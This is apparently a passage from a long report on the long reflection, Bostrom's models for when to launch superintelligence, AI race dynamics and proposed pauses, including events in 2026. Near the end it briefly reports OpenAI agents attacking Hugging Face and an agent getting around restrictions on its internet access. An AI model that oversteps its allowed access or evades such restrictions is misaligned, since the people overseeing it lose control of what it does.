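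Assemblies have also helped countries settle bitter disputes. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members and was chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended lifting the near-total ban. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But an assembly's conclusions don't necessarily persuade the wider public. In 2024, voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that grew out of a later assembly's work, although the government had altered the wording.

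Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues asked small groups in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups from liberal Boulder mostly became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Unlike Fishkin's participants, they had no balanced briefing and talked with people who already largely agreed with them. The way people deliberate seems to matter at least as much as whether they deliberate at all.

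None of these studies can show that people's moral views became more correct, because there are no known right answers to compare them with. When a problem does have a known answer, discussion can help a great deal. The psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of people working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle, compared with 75% of small groups. People who hear the right solution to such a puzzle can usually see that it is right. It is often harder to tell whether a moral argument is right, and expertise may not make up for that. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other academics, even when the instructions encouraged them to reflect.

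This research gives good reason to think that a few days of well-organised discussion can make people better informed and less partisan. It provides very little evidence about a reflection lasting centuries. The participants met for days or weekends, outsiders chose the moderators and briefing material, and everyone then returned to a society that could ignore them. In a long reflection, there would be no outsiders to make these choices, and each generation would educate the next.

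### What if people never agree?

Stocker doubts that there is a single answer to find. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that real goods can be incompatible. For example, no society could have had all of both Athens' broad political participation and Sparta's discipline and solidarity. Academic philosophers also remain divided after more than two thousand years of argument. In a 2020 survey, roughly a third favoured each of the three main approaches to ethics, which focus on consequences, duties and character.

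MacAskill has become more cautious about expecting moral agreement. In 2018 he hoped that, if there was a correct moral view, well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. *Better Futures*, his later essay series for Forethought, includes an argument against expecting such convergence and examines whether trade and compromise could make up for its absence. For example, if one group cared mostly about protecting nature near Earth and another wanted as many happy minds as possible, the first could keep the solar system and leave the distant galaxies, which it hardly valued, to the second. Both would get nearly everything they wanted.

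He had already suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. With Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies and 10 billion people, each person would start with two galaxies (own arithmetic). Trade works badly when groups want to use the same resources in opposite ways, as believers in the total and critical-level views might. *Better Futures* also discusses threats. Someone might threaten to create enormous suffering unless others handed over their galaxies. A bargain therefore needs rules against extortion, which the parties would have to agree on before they spread too far apart to enforce them.

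If people were willing to compromise, they could leave once they understood their own values well enough to bargain and had set up institutions to uphold the bargains, even if moral philosophy remained unfinished. That might take only decades or centuries, and a shorter pause would be easier to enforce.

### Reflecting without stopping

AI might reduce the extra time humanity needs. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that, once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted thought could achieve more than people could in a thousand years. Stocker considers an extreme version that uses a planet-sized computer. By one estimate, all the human brains that have ever existed performed about 10³⁶ operations in total, which such a computer could match in a millionth of a second (own arithmetic). But he doubts that philosophy is a matter of computation, since its great works drew on the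 problems of particular times and places. Building the computer might also require some of the irreversible decisions that it was meant to inform.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. If each step in an argument is 99% reliable, the chance that all the steps in a hundred-step argument are sound is only 37% (own arithmetic). Faster thinking produces longer chains without more checks. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic. It argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are, so neither more time nor helpful AI may be enough. On this view, humanity would first need a long effort to correct its own flaws, and that effort might fail.

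MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it, even if there is a right answer. His approach keeps options open, but it means reflection can go no faster than people can follow the arguments.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* favours reflection alongside economic growth and the settlement of space, so that people keep the discipline of practical work and avoid most of the losses from delay. Settlers might, however, carry today's mistakes too far away to be corrected. This is less of a problem for the most distant journeys, because new instructions sent by radio can overtake a probe long after its launch. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take some 25,000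 years longer to get there than a radio message. Humanity could launch the probe, deliberate for 10,000 years and still get new instructions to Andromeda 15,000 years before the probe arrived. For a star 100 light years away, the message would have to leave within about a year of the launch (own arithmetic).

Parallel reflection only helps if the probe follows new instructions. A probe built to accept them would also follow instructions from anyone who seized the transmitter, but one built to reject them would carry out its builders' values forever. People who settled on nearby stars could ignore advice from Earth. Parallel reflection therefore suits unmanned, long-distance missions better than the settlement of our own galaxy, where rivals could quickly take positions that nobody could dislodge them from.

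MacAskill's recent writing focuses more on an intermediate goal than on a fixed period of thought. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like. He has since used the word "viatopia" for a society that is on course for an excellent future without having decided what that future is. In such a society, existential risk would be low, power would be widely spread, and people could still change their minds. Ordinary policies can move a country toward or away from that condition, so working toward it doesn't require a worldwide pause first.

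There may be more room to improve the quality of the future than the chance of reaching it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would achieve only a tenth of what it could. Removing every existential risk would raise the expected value from 8% of the best possible to 10%. Raising the quality of the surviving futures from a tenth to an eighth would have the same effect (own arithmetic). The 80% and the tenth are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the latter. But someone who finds them plausible has a reason to want extra time even if it makes no technology safer, provided that people who disagree can still argue openly and no single group controls how the time is used.

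## How long should people alive today be willing to wait?

A reflection lasting centuries would come too late for everyone now alive, which matters on a person-affecting view. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that if nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would shorten the average person's life by about 40 years. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to weigh preventing extinction against fighting poverty, hunger and disease.

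The calculation changes if some people alive today could live until the technology arrives. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. He accepted that extra wealth adds little to well-being once basic needs are met, but saw no clear reason why the same should hold for extra healthy years or greater mental powers. People alive now could therefore lose an enormous amount by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance these two risks instead of always putting safety first.

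### Forty years against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quantifies this balance. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, it would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching now then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if:

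(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60 and left quality unchanged, the threshold would fall to 33%.

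Discussing the paper on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom explained that he didn't mean a 97% risk was acceptable. The model compares launching now only with never launching. If waiting five years would reduce a 90% risk to 10%, launching now would be a terrible choice, even though by this measure it would still be better than never launching. The model counts only the life expectancy of people who already exist. The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

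### If safety improves with time

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If P is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is:

t = ln(P × (m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁))/s

If the result is zero or less, people should launch immediately. A 10% annual reduction corresponds to s = 0.105 because s measures a continuous decline. The table shows some of Bostrom's results.

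| Annual reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

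The figure of 31 years comes from the formula. The published table lists 14.3 years instead, apparently copied by mistake from the adjacent cell.

Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk of launching starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, people soon have little to gain by waiting longer, and if it hardly falls at all, they die without making the launch much safer.

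The risk at launch can still be high after a short wait. The formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), whatever the starting risk. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 3%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should launch at 19%, and if it falls by 1% a year, at 69% (own arithmetic).

### Impatience and fear of loss

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people have now are worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44% (own arithmetic). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to wait 29 years with this discount rate, and to launch immediately without discounting.

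If life after the launch were twice as good, launching immediately would again be optimal in the model in that case. An impatient person dislikes waiting for a better life, so discounting can favour an earlier launch if the improvement is large enough. But however large the improvement, waiting is better if the risk is high enough. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until it is below 34% even if life afterwards would be infinitely good (own arithmetic). Until then, another year of safety work improves their chance of having that life by enough to outweigh what they lose by waiting.

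Most people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. To allow for this, Bostrom uses an estimate of risk aversion from studies of how people value length of life. It implies that a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much (own arithmetic). With the 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this raises the justified wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The risk at launch would still be about 21%.

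### A brief pause at the end

Safety research will probably speed up once researchers can test the finished system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months after developers have a working system, and by 25% over the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. He chose these rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data.

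Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause once the system exists is between three and four months. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk today is 50%, and three years if the risk is 80%.

If developers could also build the system sooner, they often should. With a 20% risk today, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come four years earlier than on the original schedule, with a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2% (own arithmetic). Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if developers can stop at the last moment, after years of hurrying.

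The best length of the pause also depends on the death rate in the meantime. Suppose the system already exists and the launch carries a 50% risk. If a cure for ageing had already cut the death rate to one in 1,400 a year, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If AI systems just short of superintelligence made the world more dangerous, the pause should be shorter. With an 80% launch risk, for example, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials and take time to reach most of the world.

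Developers may not know how dangerous their system is. In the last of these models, the true risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and developers run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

In the five-year example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a different case, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the average risk. The tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to stop when the system fails one.

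### Whose risk counts?

A simpler model shows why people who agree on every probability can disagree by decades about when to launch. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it would give from other existential threats. In the same spirit, let m be the annual chance of losing whatever we want to protect while we wait. As before, P is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which it falls. The chance of getting safely through both the wait and the launch is:

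exp(−mt) × (1 − P × exp(−st))

The first factor falls as the wait t gets longer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t = ln(P × (m + s)/m)/s

At that moment, the risk of launching has fallen to m/(m + s). The table uses P = 20% and s = 10% a year (own arithmetic).

| What we want to protect | Annual chance of losing it (m) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
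|---|---|---|---|
| The average person alive today | 1 in 40 | none | 20% |
| Humanity, at Stern's hazard rate | 1 in 1,000 | 30 years | 1% |
| Humanity, at a lower hazard rate | 1 in 10,000 | 53 years | 0.1% |

The danger of AI and the speed of safety research are the same in every row, and only m changes. On the person-affecting view, someone who dies during the wait loses everything superintelligence could have given them, so m is the ordinary death rate. On the impersonal view, later generations can still enjoy those benefits, so m is only the chance that humanity is destroyed.

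The first row probably understates how long people alive today should be willing to wait. A constant death rate of one in 40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it has far too many people dying early. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, and at that rate the rule gives a wait of about ten years (own arithmetic). The right answer is somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but a model with realistic ages would still give a noticeably longer wait than Bostrom's.

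Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. At Stern's hazard rate, if safety improved by only 3% a year, the rule would be to launch at a risk of about 3% (my calculation). People who care only about their own survival should accept much higher risks, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always make the world safer.

Suppose a selfish developer faces a 30% risk that falls by a tenth each year. With a one in 40 chance of dying each year, the developer waits four years, until the risk has fallen to 20%. If a new technique cuts the risk to 20% today, the developer launches today, four years earlier but at the same risk (own arithmetic).

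### Longer lives or greater wealth

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which considers how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction in any year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on γ, the number in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

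To see why, suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The planner should stop when another year of growth would raise the value of life by less than 1%. The table shows when that happens, based on my own arithmetic.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
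|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A planner with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, but a planner with γ = 2 would stop within five years.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find little tolerance for risk when γ is above 1. At such values, the benefit of getting richer has an upper limit. In the example above, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time risk of at most 14% if γ is 2, or 8% if γ is 3 (own arithmetic).

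Doubling a person's remaining years at the same standard of living doubles the value of their future, if each year counts equally, so it could justify a risk of up to 50% whatever γ is (own arithmetic). This is why Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom's risk-aversion figure of 0.26 doesn't contradict the economists' higher values, because it measures how people value extra years rather than extra consumption. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends far more on AI greatly extending people's lives than on it making them rich.

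### What about children and later generations?

Most people care about more than their own lifespan. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper leaves out his concern for future generations. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait. But her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't apply to grandchildren who haven't been born. They would never exist if a launch went wrong, and they can't want an earlier launch for anyone's sake.

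Even a modest concern for later generations would make the recommended date much later, because waiting past the date that is best for people today shortens their life expectancy only a little but greatly reduces the risk of extinction. One reader on LessWrong tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people acting for their own sakes should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19% and their life expectancy is about 910 years. If they accepted 819 years instead, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6% (own arithmetic).

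Another critic on LessWrong argued that if every past generation had reasoned this way, each could have justified risking the whole human future for a small chance of escaping death, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the impersonal view is even further than the person-affecting view from how societies make decisions.

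Still, people who care less about future generations may care whether there are any. In 2019, Stefan Schubert and two colleagues published surveys of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most respondents didn't think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, but they did if extinction meant losing an extremely good future. People hope superintelligence will bring that kind of future, so these results give little support for leaving later generations out of this decision.

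### Who has to agree?

In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would affect about eight billion people, none of whom could opt out individually. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent.

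Bostrom answered a similar objection on LessWrong by separating what would be good for people from who should decide. Even a patient who makes the final choice may want someone to work out the risks first. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from far from ideal processes, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push them.

That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result without asking. A doctor who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. Some people would also refuse for reasons that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as a religious objection to trying to escape death.

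### What if the long life never comes?

The model assumes that a successful launch will let everyone live for about 1,400 years. Raising this number hardly changes the best wait, although some readers thought it was arbitrary and a few thought a much higher one would make an immediate launch almost always right. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the original model and would be 9.1 years if nobody ever died after a successful launch. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait would be nearly 20 years. With a 20% risk, the same change would lengthen the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years (own arithmetic).

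People might also live much longer without superintelligence if medicine slowed ageing, or if doctors learned to preserve people at death and revive them later. One critic complained that the paper analyses many possible rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, even before it arrived. If we became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would be no more dangerous for us than waiting less than ten years is today. He thinks progress on ageing has been slow so far, and said that few people choose to be preserved even though current methods may already work.

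The benefits might also go to only a few. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and at any risk below 77%, launching now would be better than never launching (own arithmetic). But nine people in ten would face the whole risk for no benefit. Some failures could also be worse than death, for example if a small group used superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The model leaves these outcomes out, because it counts a failed launch as the loss of all remaining years of life.

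But some of its assumptions may be too pessimistic. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. If some people survived, the acceptable chance of building such a system would be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

### The old and the young

The best launch date depends on a person's age, so the best date for the average person doesn't suit everyone. If the risk is again 20% and falls by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying in the next year should want to launch immediately, even if the risk were 33%. A 20-year-old in a rich country has a much lower death rate. Allowing for the rise in death rates with age, they should prefer to wait roughly 20 to 25 years (own arithmetic), by which time the 80-year-old would almost certainly be dead.

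Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to have more reason than others to want an early launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Many people also think society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. If the worst off have the least time left, that is a reason to launch sooner.

Someone might instead hold that about 70 years makes a full life and that further years add little. This view would favour a considerably later launch, because the old would have little to gain from superintelligence and the young could lose the full life they would otherwise have had. Bostrom suspects that people find the view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining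 year of life for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that many old people in poor health still value their lives highly. It didn't measure how much risk they would let younger people bear to prolong the lives of the old. The patients were giving up their own time, whereas an early launch would also risk the lives of children who could have waited.

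## If there is time and room for everyone, why race, and can anyone slow down?

Bostrom's calculations of the best launch date assume that somebody can choose it. But several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and any of them could fall behind by waiting. Still, if humanity can reach 20 billion galaxies, as Ord calculates, there is more than enough for all of them. They might do better to settle for a share and concentrate on surviving.

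### Half of everything

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn provide the main premises for this argument in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). Superintelligence could make the world so rich that a small fraction of its wealth would almost fully satisfy many human wants. They calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5% of it would pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone. Reaching that size takes only about six doublings, and the reachable universe would allow far more growth.

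In such a world, it would matter enormously whether the winners gave away 0.1% of their wealth or nothing, and much less whether they gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They think something similar holds for power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

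Developers who race put all this at risk for a larger share. If they fear losing, they may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests and avoid safeguards that slow their systems.

An example of how bad this trade could be is choosing all resources with a 60% chance of survival over half of them with a 90% chance. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. We also need a baseline, the amount of resources that is worth no more than extinction, which scores zero. We set the baseline at 100 watts, roughly the power a human body uses, and the total at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, the light from all the stars in the reachable universe. The total then scores ln(4 × 10⁴⁴), or 102.7, and half of it scores 102.0 (own arithmetic).

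- Half at 90% survival is worth 0.9 × 102.0 = 91.8.
- Everything at 60% survival is worth 0.6 × 102.7 = 61.6.

Getting everything instead of half is worth giving up only about 0.6 percentage points of survival probability. The baseline hardly matters, because sharing is better whenever the total is more than eight times the baseline. Two villages competing for a field that can barely feed one of them are below that threshold, which is why abundance could change the answer.

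Under linear utility, twice the resources are worth twice as much. A 90% chance of getting half the universe is then worth 45% of the universe, and a 60% chance of getting all of it is worth 60%, so trying for everything is better (own arithmetic).

### When each side chooses for itself

Nobody who joins a race can be sure of winning it. Suppose the two rivals decide separately whether to race. If only one races, it takes everything, and if both race, each has an even chance of taking everything. The table shows the expected result for one side, calculated for this report using invented survival chances.

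| | Chance of survival | Logarithmic, loser gets nothing | Logarithmic, loser gets a billionth | Linear, share of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 90% | 91.8 | 91.8 | 45% |
| Only this side races | 75% | 77.0 | 77.0 | 75% |
| Only the rival races | 75% | 0 | 61.5 | 0% |
| Both sides race | 60% | 30.8 | 55.4 | 30% |

With linear utility, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With logarithmic utility and nothing for the loser, each side does best by being careful if its rival is careful and racing if its rival races. A side that thinks its rival is more than 68% likely to be careful should be careful too.

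If the winner leaves the loser even a billionth of the universe, or about 20 galaxies, each side does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. So a promise to share that little could remove the reason to race, provided the other side believed it.

### Why rivals might race anyway

For some goals, more resources are always better. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible values the last galaxy as much as the first, and an AI might have a goal of this kind even if few people do. Other goals conflict directly. If two governments each want to be more powerful than the other, they cannot both succeed, however many galaxies they divide. Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to values that compete only for resources and that nobody actively opposes.

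People may also fear a rival's victory more than they want their own. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and security could let a regime stay in power without public support, so the losers could not make the winner keep a promise. Suppose life under the winner were worse than extinction, with a score of −51, half the size of the score for winning everything. Each side would then have to be almost 80% sure that its rival would show restraint before being careful itself (own arithmetic).

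That degree of trust is hard to reach when each side can train models in secret. The trust also has to be mutual, because a country that expects its rival to panic has a reason to race even if it believes the rival doesn't want to dominate anyone.

The argument also assumes that rivals care about the distant future. Bostrom and colleagues note that most cosmic wealth would arrive only after very long delays, which matter little to patient people. They suggest that more people might become patient if they expected to live long enough to enjoy that wealth. But a company that needs investors this year is competing for money and customers that are scarce now, and a government facing an election or a hostile army has equally immediate concerns.

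### Would the first into space keep it?

If whoever reaches space first can keep everyone else out, rivals have a further reason to hurry. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, that caught only a millionth of that energy would collect about 2,000 times as much as the Earth receives (own arithmetic).

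According to one reader's summary of the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the first to start a Dyson swarm would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, unless advanced AI has already settled who is dominant, and the swarm may be only 10 to 35 years away. The discussion also suggested that a country might become dominant without expanding into space. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country that starts with more than half of the world's resources and refuses to trade will produce an ever larger share of the world's output.

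Suppose two economies each have a percentage growth rate proportional to their size, and the larger starts with 55% of total output. Its share rises to 76% by the time it has grown tenfold, and to 96% by the time it has grown a hundredfold. If both economies grew at the same constant percentage rate, the larger one's share would stay at 55% (own arithmetic). The increase in its share depends on the smaller economy being unable to trade with it or copy its inventions.

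A sceptical commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* noted that power and data are hard to send across planetary distances and that radiation does constant damage. These problems make it less likely that one country could permanently control the whole solar system. They give less reason to doubt that an early lead would be dangerous, because a country could use that lead against rivals on Earth.

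Leaving first for another galaxy doesn't guarantee arriving first. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 80% of the speed of light would take about 3.1 million years. A rival's probe travelling at 99% could leave 600,000 years later and still arrive at about the same time (own arithmetic). The first to leave can rule out being overtaken only if its probes are nearly as fast as physics allows, and even then it must be able to defend what it reaches. But if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch the fleet, whoever first captured that output could launch it before anyone else had time to respond.

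The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it leaves unclear what companies may keep, and no body enforces it. Like the deal MacAskill and Moorhouse propose between the United States and China, a better agreement would be easiest to reach now, before anyone knows who will win. Bostrom and colleagues argue that sharing the gains would also be fairer. In their example, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI still bears her share of the risk, so she should receive some of the benefit.

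### How a pause could backfire

Even rivals who want to slow down could do it badly. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. Four come up especially often.

The first risk of a pause is that work moves elsewhere, to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. Supporters of a pause mostly agree that this would defeat its purpose, so they want every leading developer to stop together. A summary published by Fudan University describes one such proposal, in which laboratories in several countries would pause under the same conditions and accept verification. Supporters add that inspectors could find large data centres more easily than most kinds of research. This is a good reply as long as dangerous systems need such data centres, but it would fail if better methods let people train those systems on ordinary computers, a possibility Bostrom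 also mentions.

Computing power might also build up during a pause. If the amount developers could afford doubled every year, they could afford 32 times as much after a five-year pause (own arithmetic). AI might then advance in a sudden leap, giving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. Supporters can reply that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and that governments could lift the limit in stages. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would go further, with a global ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. That would prevent the leap, but it would require much more control over companies and scientists, and Bostrom worries that such controls could push the world towards totalitarianism.

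If a pause exempted national security, AI work might shift from companies to armies, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. The pause could cover military projects too, and Bostrom accepts that an international agreement with effective verification might avoid this problem. Verification would be essential. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its own programme.

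Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, those in charge might decide to wait a little longer, and their successors might do the same. Supporters of a pause can point to ones that did end, such as the one biologists began in 1974 and lifted at Asilomar seven months later. They can also propose an expiry date. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose treaty would have no time limit, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

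On the impersonal view, a permanent ban would lose most of humanity's potential, much as extinction would. Suppose a pause would raise the chance of reaching a great future from 80% to 85%, unless it became permanent. The pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 6% (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence would accept a higher chance.

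Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he estimates the lead at only a few months.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Developers began to try this in 2026. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed about when slowing down would be wise and whether to prepare for it at all. The letter made a slowdown easier to discuss, but preparing for one doesn't slow anyone down. Many people then became more alarmed when OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

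In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement, so each could speed up again whenever it chose.

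OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company halted other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and other work in which the models used tools. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop costly work at short notice. But they followed particular failures in OpenAI's systems, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong.

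### An extra year or two

In September, Amodei asked for a more deliberate slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
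3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with others, including China.

He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. He also wanted to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips. These restrictions could give American companies more time to be careful, but they make the third step harder, because China has less reason to cooperate with a plan meant to preserve its rival's lead.

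Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace and promised to admit evaluators too. But President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump and the *Global Times* both treat AI as a contest with one winner, which contradicts the abundance argument.

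At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls and outside auditing. Auditors might help rivals trust one another, but the accord did not limit how fast the companies could develop AI.

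### What has happened since October?

The first independent measurement suggested that AI development was still speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that Anthropic had removed a lot from the published report, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

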